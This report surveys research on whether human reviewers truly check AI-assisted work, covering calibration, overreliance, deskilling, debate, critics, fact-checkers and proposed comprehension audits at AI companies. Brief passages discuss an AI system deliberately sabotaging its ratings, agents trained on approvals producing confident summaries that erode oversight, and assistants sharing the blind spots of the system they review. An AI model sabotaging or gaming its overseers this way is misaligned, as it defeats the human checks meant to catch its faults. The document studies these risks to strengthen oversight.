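| Own estimate of correct answers | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Average confidence when right, out of 100 | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Average confidence when wrong, out of 100 | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| Average AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The title of Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, goes further than the results in this table. People without AI overestimated their scores by as much as people with it, about four problems. The first study found a larger bias with AI, but its comparison group came from someone else's earlier experiment, so the second study is better evidence. The second study also has a weakness, because the team excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only 5 from the group with AI, mostly for finishing too quickly.

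Using ChatGPT raised people's confidence. People who used it were more confident when wrong (82.6) than people without it were when right (77.6). Some of the large difference in confidence between the groups was justified, since the ChatGPT users got more answers right, but their confidence was no better a guide to which answers were wrong. In both studies, people who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

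Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones even less well when the advice was often wrong. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance that was wrong half the time. Some participants believed the guidance came from an AI, and others believed it came from people. Participants were right 66 per cent of the time, about the same as people in an earlier study who had no guidance. The team measured how much information the confidence ratings held about accuracy using meta-*d′*, which is 0 when they hold none and has the same units as the sensitivity measure *d′*. Meta-*d′* was 0.13 with AI guidance and 0.09 with human guidance. For comparison, being right 66 per cent of the time corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.8 for someone with no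 response bias.

More confident people can even do worse work. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and offered them advice from ChatGPT with a key step removed. Among people who took the advice, the more confident ones wrote less complete plans, while the reverse was true among those who declined it. In a second study, which gave the advice to people at random, receiving it raised their confidence in themselves as well as in the AI. Those who relied on the advice wrote more detail but often failed to notice the missing step.

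Explanations may make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when people saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation then raised their confidence but did not improve their accuracy further.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* provides some evidence on the other side. Participants decided whether two faces matched before they saw any advice. Compared with when they made mistakes, they were more confident when they rightly rejected wrong advice, but no more confident when they rightly changed their minds. Making a judgment first may give people something to compare the advice with, though the study does not establish that this was the cause.

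Reviewers' confidence in their checking is also a poor guide to how they checked. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) asked scientists who program to describe a recent case. Just over half mentioned running the code, 3 per cent automated tests and 2 per cent review by another person. Their confidence in the evaluation was not reliably related to the methods they reported, but was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability.

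### When reviewers copy the assistant's confidence

Many assistants state how sure they are. If an assistant gave the same probabilities as Ben, a reviewer could copy them and score 0.05 without opening an item, so the score would fairly describe the assistant but not the reviewer.

This can happen even when people don't copy deliberately. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time and its average stated confidence was 80.4 per cent, while people working alone were right about 64 per cent of the time.

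When the AI acted as an adviser, people's average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points in their first answers, but by only 3.0 points in their final answers, which they gave after seeing its advice. This shift need not be a mistake, because a person who adopts the answer of a well-calibrated AI should adopt its confidence too. More worryingly, people's confidence in the answers they gave by themselves also moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it after the AI was removed, although their accuracy had not improved. More accurate people were slightly more confident in the first stage, but this relationship disappeared in the later stages.

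The shift made calibration worse for most participants, because they were already overconfident and the AI was even more confident. No group completed all three stages without AI, so practice may explain part of the change. Even so, the experiment suggests that asking reviewers for a probability before the assistant shows its own is necessary but may not be enough, because reviewers who have seen "95 per cent" all week may start to give similar figures themselves.

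The harm from copying an assistant's confidence depends on how good that confidence is. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that people made better decisions with an AI whose stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model's confidence separated them well, with an AUC of about 0.87, though the model made few errors to test this on. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the models' confidence was largely unrelated to whether an answer was right, and it was higher for an answer presented as their own than for the same answer from a user. An organisation should therefore score the assistant's probabilities on the same items as the reviewer's. If a reviewer's numbers are close to the assistant's even where the assistant is wrong, the reviewer is probably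 copying.

### How many judgments a score needs

A Brier score from a few dozen items is mostly noise, because a handful of faulty items determine most of it. If one item in ten were faulty, it would take about 175 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between reviewers with Ana's and Ben's habits, provided both judged the same items. If they judged different items, each would need about 330. At 40 changes a day this takes between one and two weeks, but someone also has to establish whether each item was sound.

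The split into parts needs large samples too. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, a split calculated from a limited sample overstates how good the forecasts could be after correction. A reviewer who knew nothing about the items and picked at random among the eleven values 0, 10, 20, up to 100 would have an apparent resolution of about 0.02 over 40 items, more than half of Ben's. With five permitted values and 200 items, it would be below 0.002. Reviewers should therefore choose from a short list, such as 50, 70, 90, 97 and 100 per cent, with a few lower values for items they reject.

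An AUC has a different problem, because it can't be calculated for a person whose answers are all right or all wrong. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) gave 704 people an unaided test after they had practised fractions with or without an AI assistant. The AUCs of the two groups did not differ significantly, but the test was short and many people had no AUC. Reviewers who are right 99 times in 100 present the same difficulty, because they give so few wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues calculated an AUC for each person from 40 judgments but had too little data for individual calibration errors, so they reported those only for whole groups. An organisation with small samples should also report calibration errors only for groups, or use a session with many planted faults.

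### Feedback and rewards

Reviewers may not hear about a fault for months, if ever, whereas weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. Planting errors and rechecking samples can give reviewers quicker feedback. In Li and colleagues' experiment, some participants learned after every prediction whether they had been right. Their confidence moved less towards the AI's than other participants' did, and once they were working alone again, it was not significantly different from its starting level. Feedback apparently gave them a reason to rely on their own record.

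The simplest feedback lists how many items were sound at each probability the reviewer gave. If only 30 of the 40 items that a reviewer rated at 90 per cent were sound, the reviewer should say 75 per cent in similar cases. This improves calibration, but the reviewer learns nothing about the code, and Dora could start answering as Ana does. To improve resolution, the feedback also has to explain what was wrong with the faulty items, so that the reviewer can recognise similar faults.

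Reviewers also need a reason to state what they really believe. The Brier score provides one. If a reviewer believes that an item has probability *q* of being sound and states *p*, the expected penalty is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The expected penalty is lowest when *p* equals *q*, that is, when reviewers state the probability they believe. A reviewer who is 70 per cent confident expects a penalty of 0.21 for stating 70 per cent and 0.30 for stating 100. The error has to be squared because, if the penalty were the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, the same reviewer would expect 0.42 for stating 70 per cent and 0.30 for stating 100, and would do best to exaggerate.

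A bonus should therefore rise in a straight line as the Brier score falls. A single prize for the best score works poorly, because a reviewer who is behind may have a better chance of winning by giving extreme numbers. A bonus also can't give reviewers knowledge they lack. In the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, people still overestimated their results by about four problems when they expected to be paid for accuracy, though the payment was only 50 pence.

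The consequences of entering a low confidence rating can easily outweigh a small bonus. If entering 60 per cent means the engineer must spend another hour on the change, they will soon learn to enter 95. Sending doubtful items to a colleague, and allowing time for this in the colleague's workload, removes the incentive to overstate confidence.

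## Separating the reviewer's understanding from the assistant's help

A reviewer who copies a good assistant's verdicts will seem to have good judgment, and one who copies its probabilities will seem well calibrated. If the assistant is right on 85 of 100 items, a reviewer who accepts all its verdicts is also right on 85, whether they are an expert engineer or have never read any code. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) points out that two people with the same assistant can reach the same right answer while doing very different shares of the thinking. The score a reviewer gets with an assistant's help is therefore weak evidence of what the reviewer understands.

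### Four scores instead of one

An organisation that wants to know what the reviewer contributes needs four scores on comparable items:

1. the reviewer alone
2. the assistant alone
3. the reviewer with the assistant
4. the reviewer alone again, on new items, after a period of assisted work

Suppose that, out of 200 items, the assistant alone judges 170 correctly, the reviewer alone 130, and the two together 172. A company that compared only assisted and unassisted reviewers would correctly report that the assistant raised accuracy from 65 to 86 per cent, but it would miss that the assistant scores 85 per cent by itself.

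Most research doesn't measure how well the assistant does alone, so it can't show whether the person added anything. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People did better with AI than alone, by about half a standard deviation. But only 171 of the comparisons included the AI's performance alone, and in those the pair did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two working alone. The same team's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) had found this pattern with mostly older kinds of AI.

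The joint score also hides how the reviewer treats the assistant's mistakes. The table splits the 200 items by whether the assistant was right, and adds a more sceptical reviewer with the same total:

| | Right where the assistant was right (170 items) | Right where the assistant was wrong (30 items) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting every verdict | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| The reviewer in the example | 168 | 4 | 172 |
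| A more sceptical reviewer | 150 | 22 | 172 |

When the assistant is right, the reviewer can only confirm its verdict or wrongly overturn it. An organisation that keeps a person in the process as a safeguard needs that person to catch the assistant's mistakes on the other 30 items, and the first reviewer endorsed 26 of those mistakes. The sceptical reviewer corrected 22 of them but also overturned 20 correct verdicts. The two reviewers have the same joint score, but the sceptic is far more valuable if missing a fault is much worse than a needless second look.

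Four of the six verdicts that the first reviewer overturned were mistakes. Six verdicts chosen at random would have included only about one mistake, so the reviewer evidently had real grounds for suspicion in a few cases.

The 26 uncorrected mistakes could come from overreliance or from ignorance. If the reviewer would have judged 15 of the 30 items correctly alone, the assistant's advice led them to misjudge at least 11 of those. If they would have judged only 4 correctly alone, the advice did no harm, but the reviewer was still not an effective safeguard. To tell these cases apart, the examiner needs the reviewer's verdicts on the same items before the advice appears, or verdicts from similar colleagues who never see it.

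Thirty mistakes also give only a rough estimate of the reviewer's long-run correction rate, which could be anywhere from about 4 to 31 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. An assistant that is right 99 times in 100 would make only two mistakes in 200 items, so the examiner would have to add deliberately wrong advice, as in the trials with doctors described earlier.

A reviewer and an assistant together can even outscore either one alone without the reviewer evaluating the assistant's answers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people who consulted a language model outscored both the model and unassisted people. On factual questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the success came from a simple rule of answering when you know the answer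 and deferring to the model otherwise.

Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 two-choice questions right. A person knows the answers to 30 of them, of which the model gets 20 right. By answering those 30 and accepting the model's answers to the other 70, the person scores 85, compared with about 65 if they guessed the other 70. The person has found no flaws in the model's reasoning, and their 10-point advantage over the model shrinks as models know more. A test of oversight should therefore include mistakes that reviewers can find only by reasoning, as well as ones they can recognise from what they already know.

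### When the assistant shares the system's blind spots

An assistant's overall accuracy can also be misleading, because its mistakes may fall exactly where the reviewed system fails. Suppose 40 of the 200 items are faulty. Two assistants both judge 170 items rightly, but the second was built on the same model as the system under review and tends to find its faults acceptable:

| | Independent assistant | Assistant with the same blind spots |
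|---|---|---|
| Faulty items it approves | 6 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Sound items it rejects | 24 of 160 | 0 of 160 |
| Right verdicts | 170 | 170 |
| Faulty items left if the reviewer corrects 4 mistakes in 30 | About 5 | 26 |

With the second assistant, the reviewer is almost the only check on 30 faulty items, and its approvals make each of them look safer.

An assistant may catch most of the planted faults that a person invents and still approve the faults that its own model tends to produce. Scoring the assistant on its own, using real faults from the system under review, is safer. An assistant from another company may help, but Vaccaro and colleagues, who used one family of models to audit another's work, warn that different families may still make similar errors.

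### Testing reviewers after the assistant has gone

The fourth score shows what assisted work leaves behind. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes two measures for people who check factual claims with AI, and they suit other kinds of review equally well:

transfer effect = later unaided accuracy after assisted practice − later unaided accuracy after some other activity

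tool-removal cost = accuracy with the assistant − accuracy without it, after the same practice

Suppose the reviewer in the example works with the assistant for three months and then judges 200 new items. They score 172 with the assistant and 130 without it, so the tool-removal cost is 42 items. This measures only how much the assistant helps at that moment. It doesn't mean the reviewer has become worse at working alone, because they also scored 130 alone at the start.

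But similar colleagues who spent the three months reviewing without AI might now score 142. Relative to their score, the reviewer's transfer effect is −12 items, because the assistant took over work that would have taught the reviewer something. If colleagues who did no reviewing score 125, assisted work was still better than none. Trattner recommends both comparisons. The test has to use new items, since reviewers may remember old answers, and it should come after a delay.

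Several experiments have found that people who work with AI and then lose it do worse than people who never had it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better during practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. A version that worked as a tutor largely avoided the harm, according to Trattner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading experiment with 168 people. Those whose AI help was removed solved 76 per cent of the final problems, compared with 89 per cent for those who had never had it. They also skipped more problems, so part of the gap may come from giving up, and an examiner should count skipped and wrong answers separately.

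A higher score with AI help can even predict a lower score without it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found a correlation of −0.31 between 97 participants' performance with AI and their later performance without it. On average, the AI users did about as well unaided as people who had never had AI, but they rated their own success higher.

AI help can also improve people's own understanding. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people diagnosed the cause of a problem, some of them with AI, and then answered questions about the task and their diagnosis without it. Earlier AI use modestly improved the answers of less educated participants and did not worsen either education group's answers. The questions came immediately after the task, so they did not measure lasting skill. But they tested whether people understood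 the work they had just done, which is close to what an organisation needs to know about a reviewer.

The type of help may explain some of these differences. In an experiment Trattner cites, people were better at deciding alone after explanations that compared one option with another than after one-sided explanations. The developers described earlier who questioned the AI about its code also did well on an unaided quiz, though there were only two of them.

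### Verdicts, explanations and evidence

The most detailed comparison of kinds of help comes from Google DeepMind's work on amplified oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that outperform them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online raters whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence level. On its own, the fact-checker judged 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual raters averaged 75.1 per cent.

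The team then concentrated on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. It was right about only 60.5 per cent of these, and a majority vote of unaided raters was right about 71.3 per cent. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's output:

| What raters saw | Effect when the fact-checker was right | Effect when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
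| Search results and selected quotations | Better (79.3%, against 71.3% unaided) | No clear change (64.0%, against 61.5%) |
| Verdict only | Better | Slightly worse, possibly by chance |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better (86%) | Worse |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The fullest help improved raters' accuracy the most when the AI fact-checker was right, but it was among the most harmful kinds of help when the fact-checker was wrong, so it did not clearly improve accuracy overall. Quotations alone helped when the fact-checker was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. This may be because a quotation can be accurate and relevant even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, and raters who see only quotations still have to draw their own.

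In a later round, the raters were more practised and averaged 82.7 per cent on the full set without help. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced it. An organisation that tests a form of help on new reviewers should therefore test it again once they have gained experience.

*The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that explanations can mislead. In the study, 160 people judged systems that answered questions about pictures. For half of the items, the team secretly gave the systems greyscale pictures and chose cases where this led to wrong answers. People who saw only the answers rated the systems' ability to recognise colours at 1.7 to 1.8 out of 5 on average, while people who also read explanations rated it at 1.9 to 2.4. The systems could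 guess that trees were green and mention this in an explanation, which hid the fact that they could not see the colours.

In a 2026 experiment, 921 managers made pricing, lending or inventory decisions with help from an AI model. The experiment varied the model's quality and the explanation managers saw. Showing managers which factors had most influenced the model made them follow it 9.8 percentage points more often than showing them no explanation. This explanation helped when the model was sound, but when the model was faulty, it made managers overconfident and worsened their simulated financial results. Explanations that stated the model's uncertainty improved calibration and financial results. The experiment measured decisions and confidence, so it does not show whether any managers understood the faults. Warnings about uncertainty work only if the assistant can identify when it is likely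 to be wrong.

These results help explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over unaided people in studies that included AI explanations. If an assistant is usually right, explanations that lead people to follow its advice more often will usually raise their accuracy. The comparison was also exploratory, and the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways.

In code review, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, gave 34 people real code changes with three levels of help:

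| Help | Average trust, out of 5 | Agreement with the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 3.41 | 67% |
| Verdict and review comments | 3.77 | 89% |
| Verdict, comments and explanations beside the code | 3.99 | 77% |

People followed another kind of help more often than the kind they trusted most. This may be because detailed explanations gave them more to object to, but the difference between 77 and 89 per cent could be chance. Gao and colleagues used only verdicts that matched the project's actual decisions, so agreement always counted as correct and the experiment could not detect overreliance. A company that tested its own assistant this way would choose the most persuasive format without learning whether reviewers could resist a bad verdict.

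### Critiques and debates

An assistant can also list possible faults and leave the verdict to the reviewer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise code, and the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer imaginary ones. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that judging a critique is easier than writing one, which makes this a sensible use of people's time. But judging a critique does not reveal faults the critic missed.

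A critique can narrow where reviewers look for problems. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review some programs without help and others starting from a review by ChatGPT. The typical review found half of the planted problems in both cases, although ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42 per cent of them on average. If the assisted developers had also found half of the problems ChatGPT missed, they would have reached about 71 per cent. Instead, they mostly commented on the lines ChatGPT had pointed to, and the extra problems they reported were mostly minor.

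ChatGPT's reviews did not save time either. Assisted reviews took 56 minutes on average and manual reviews took 42, a difference that could be due to chance. Even when the researchers supplied a review that listed every planted problem, developers took 57 minutes because they had to read and check it. The experiment was small and used GPT-4, which is now out of date. A current assistant would find more problems, which would raise the joint score without showing that the developers had searched any further themselves.

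Evidence from workplaces is also mixed. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments, but pull requests took longer to close. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, those who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of changes.

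Debate gives the reviewer two opposed arguments. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar topic in technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of them started with a false belief. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Other participants talked to a single AI adviser, and their accuracy changed little, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

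Debate helped these people, but the evidence that it helped more than the adviser is weaker. The debate group started lower and had more room to improve. The final scores differ by about nine points, which could be due to chance because, judging by the percentages, each group had only about 80 or 90 people. The adviser also had to defend the wrong statement half the time, whereas a real assistant is usually right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar advantage for debate over a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, accuracy rose from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent with debate and fell from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent with the adviser.

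Recchia and colleagues used a more realistic adviser, a version of GPT-4 that gave its own answers and was right 75 per cent of the time. Reading arguments for both answers first did not improve people's accuracy overall, but did improve it on questions the model got wrong. Debate may therefore protect against overreliance even when it does not raise overall accuracy. There is less evidence that debate builds understanding. When Carro and colleagues asked some participants about a related point that their debate had not covered, 58.4 per cent answered correctly, which was not reliably better than guessing.

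### How agents wear down the people who oversee them

Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, while people may supervise AI agents every day for years. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that supervising agents erodes the abilities it requires.

An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe and correct. The agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for approval. Users take shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will do exactly what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also do less of the underlying work, so they lose practice, know less about the current state of the project, and are poorly prepared to step in when something unusual goes wrong. The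 psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Later versions of the agent will then produce more of them, and users will check even less. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier, training on imperfect human judgments led people to accept more wrong answers. This supports one step of the argument, but the whole feedback loop remains a hypothesis.

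Evidence about long-term loss of skill is also limited. Trattner cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before their hospitals introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Other changes over the same period could have contributed to the drop. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that people's unaided accuracy on new items, tested just after they had used AI, fell over four weeks. The study had no comparison group without AI, so boredom could also explain the decline.

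One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts and asks the person to authorise what it does. Repeated testing could show whether reviewers in a given workplace are adapting. If they are, the share of the assistant's mistakes they correct should rise again after the first few months.

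Mitchell and colleagues list several remedies, including planted errors, regular work without AI, breaks, and rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks. They also recommend that reviewers record their own verdict before they see the assistant's. Earlier experiments found that this can reduce overreliance, though people may dislike it. Tufano and colleagues likewise advise companies to show the AI's review only after the manual one, and accept that this will not save time.

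Recording the reviewer's verdict first also makes measurement much easier, because each item then yields three of the four scores: the reviewer's own verdict, the assistant's verdict and the final decision. Reviewers who know help is coming may put little effort into their first verdict, so an organisation should sometimes withhold the assistant's advice and use the first verdict as the final one.

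### Whether the pair should be what understands

Some people would object that an unaided test measures the wrong thing, because all expertise depends on tools and colleagues. Engineers trust compilers whose output they never read, and surgeons rely on laboratory results they could not produce. Passing work to a tool also saves effort for harder problems, as Trattner acknowledges. On this view, testing a reviewer without the assistant is like testing an accountant without a calculator. If reviewers will always have the assistant, the test should measure whether the two together understand the output.

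This is a good argument against testing reviewers on details they can look up in seconds. But accountants can rely on calculators because calculators are almost never wrong. An AI assistant makes mistakes more often, presents them persuasively and may make the same mistakes as the system under review, so somebody has to notice when it is wrong. In the example of 200 items, the reviewer and assistant together accepted 26 of the assistant's 30 mistakes. Neither understood those items well enough to judge them, even with the other's help.

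Jain and colleagues let the AI fact-checker decide wherever it was confident and gave the 280 difficult sentences to people. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent, and to 91.3 per cent when people saw the quotations, although practice may explain part of the second rise. The pair did better than either member alone. But the reported accuracies imply that the fact-checker made about 236 mistakes, of which about 125 were in sentences where it was confident and which no person checked.

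Jain and colleagues also justify human oversight on the grounds that a future AI system might deliberately sabotage its ratings. This is hard to reconcile with the shared view, because if people are supposed to guard against sabotage, the assistant's share of the pair's understanding can't count as part of the safeguard.

The right test therefore depends on what the organisation expects of the reviewer:

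| What the organisation relies on | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Good decisions from the pair in routine work | The joint score on ordinary items, next to the assistant's score alone |
| A person who notices the assistant's mistakes | Items on which the assistant is wrong, with the assistant available |
| A person who can act when the assistant is unavailable or untrustworthy | New items without the assistant, after a delay |

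The second test is needed even if the reviewer and assistant are expected to understand the output as a pair, because their joint score overstates their understanding if they cannot correct their own mistakes. In the third test, reviewers can still use other resources. Trattner counts a test as unaided if people have web search and written sources but no AI help. For an engineer, this could mean having the code, its documentation and the ability to run the code.

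## Running comprehension checks in an organisation

An organisation that relies on reviewers to catch an AI assistant's mistakes has to decide whom to test, how often, and what happens when someone fails. The most detailed plan is the comprehension audit, which Bodkin and colleagues proposed in October 2026 for companies that build the most advanced AI models. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, question the people responsible for it, and could delay its release if nobody can explain it.

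As of early December 2026, nobody had reported trying such an audit, even as a pilot. The case for it therefore rests on argument and on experience with similar examinations in other fields.

### The steps of a comprehension audit

Auditors examine a "contribution", meaning a piece of research or engineering with its own purpose, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it, however much AI did.

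The auditors need as much technical knowledge as the staff, so they begin by learning the company's systems and methods. They then follow the work as it proceeds and choose a fixed number of contributions to audit. They may choose one because it is important or new, or because of a warning sign such as a fall in review comments per line. They should also choose some at random, because audits of suspicious work alone can't show how well the company is doing overall.

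Next the auditors read the specifications, code, results and decision records without telling the team. They may use AI to navigate the material, but must understand the work well enough to lead the discussion themselves. If the records show that people understood the work, or the risk is low, the auditors can stop and write a short report, unless they chose the contribution at random. Otherwise they notify the team and hold the meeting too soon afterwards for anyone to fill gaps in their understanding. If the meeting doesn't take place by the deadline, the work goes on hold until it does.

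The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a thesis defence. Team members explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They may use AI to open files and find their place in the code, but not to analyse anything or compose answers. They also have to say if they learned something only after finishing the work, because the audit concerns what they knew when they approved it. Any member may answer any question, and the depth required depends on the subject:

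| Required depth | Subjects | What the auditors expect |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the software, process | For every question, someone on the team can give an adequate answer |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Someone knows how the team obtained the results and what anomalies appeared |
| Limited | Internals of AI models, root causes of their behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

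The team can pass, pass conditionally or fail. It passes conditionally if the gaps are in a less important part or were left by someone who recently quit, and it gets a deadline for closing them. It fails if there is even one critical gap, however good the other answers were.

After a failure, the company must pause all releases that depend on the contribution, including internal ones, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the department loses its right to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting so that appealing does not give the team more time to study.

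### A gap that appears at a follow-up question

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the audit with a fictional case, which an AI model drafted and they edited. A team of five has built an experiment harness, a program that automatically trains many versions of a model with different settings, scores them, and sends the best one to a queue that other teams use. Coding agents wrote about 70 per cent of the harness in six weeks. Its tests pass, and people have reviewed every change at the usual speed. But the auditors notice that the team is merging three times as much code as before, with fewer review comments per line.

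The team lead describes the whole harness and gives a good reason for its scoring rule. The rule combines accuracy, standard test results and a safety score into one number, because separate pass marks had delayed too many experiments. An auditor then asks how the rule treats a run that stops early. The lead replies that the harness would leave such a run out of the ranking.

The auditor asks to see where the code does this. A colleague finds that the harness keeps unfinished runs and fills in each missing measurement with the median of the completed runs. A run that stopped before its safety test could therefore receive the median safety score and still rank first, and nobody in the room knows whether this has happened.

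The team passes on design but fails on the software's behaviour, so the contribution fails. The harness may not send out any more models until the team has found out whether it ever promoted an unfinished run, corrected the rule, and shown that they now understand it. The request to see the code exposed a gap that a fixed questionnaire could easily have missed, because the lead described the design correctly and the wrong answer sounded sensible. The case was written to fit the marking scheme, so it explains the method but is not evidence that real auditors would find such gaps.

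A second fictional case is harder to grade. An engineer preparing an evaluation report saw a result swing by six points, ran the test again and reported the second result. The engineer can list three possible causes and explain why there was no time to investigate, but cannot justify discarding the first run. Bodkin and colleagues pass the team because, in their view, the engineer made an error of scientific judgment but understands it when questioned, though another auditor might reasonably see a gap in understanding.

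In a pilot, two auditors would therefore grade each meeting separately, with a target of at least 90 per cent agreement on the ratings. As with written explanations, the pilot should also report agreement beyond chance.

### How many audits to run

The number of audits depends on how common failures are and how sure the company wants to be of finding one. Let *f* be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. One contribution chosen at random passes with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance *P* of finding at least one failure is therefore:

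*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Solving for *n* gives:

*n* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *f*), rounded up

If 10 per cent of contributions would fail, a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one takes ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) = 21.9, or 22 audits. The first three rows below match the figures in the proposal, and the last row extends them to rarer failures:

| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
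|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

A few dozen random audits can reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but not a rare one. To find rare failures, auditors have to look where the warning signs are. The formula also assumes that failures are independent. If they cluster in a few teams, auditors can learn little about the rest of the company from 22 audits of two teams.

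Finding a failure is also much easier than measuring how common failures are. If 22 audits produce one failure, the true rate could be from about 0.1 to 23 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Even 22 passes are weak evidence that failures are rare, because a company with a failure rate of 13 per cent would get that result about one time in 20.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 45 and 7 hours per audit. This excludes onboarding and giving the auditors access. Two outside auditors would work full time for three months and complete about two audits a week. With four staff at each 90-minute meeting, the meetings would take 132 hours of staff time, and most of the rest would go to reading the reports. The staff time is trivial for a large AI company, but few outside auditors have the necessary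 expertise. Pausing a release could cost far more than the auditors' or staff time, though the pilot would not include binding pauses.

A pilot that found no gaps would be hard to interpret. The staff might understand their work well, or the audits might miss the gaps, and the proposal acknowledges that a pilot could not show which. One simple check would be to give a few volunteers a day to study a contribution they didn't work on, then audit them on it. If they passed, the questions would be too easy or the audit too vulnerable to cramming.

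### Counting items understood instead of items approved

Comprehension audits suit large pieces of research. For everyday review, an organisation can test reviewers on a random sample of the changes they have just approved, using the kinds of question described earlier, and adjust its throughput figure accordingly:

understood items per hour = items approved per hour × share of sampled items on which the reviewer passes

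Suppose engineers approve 5 changes an hour and pass the test on 80 per cent of the sample, so they understand about 4 changes an hour. With a new assistant, they approve 20 an hour but pass the test on only 15 per cent of the sample, so they understand about 3. Approvals have quadrupled, but the number of changes the engineers understand seems to have fallen by a quarter.

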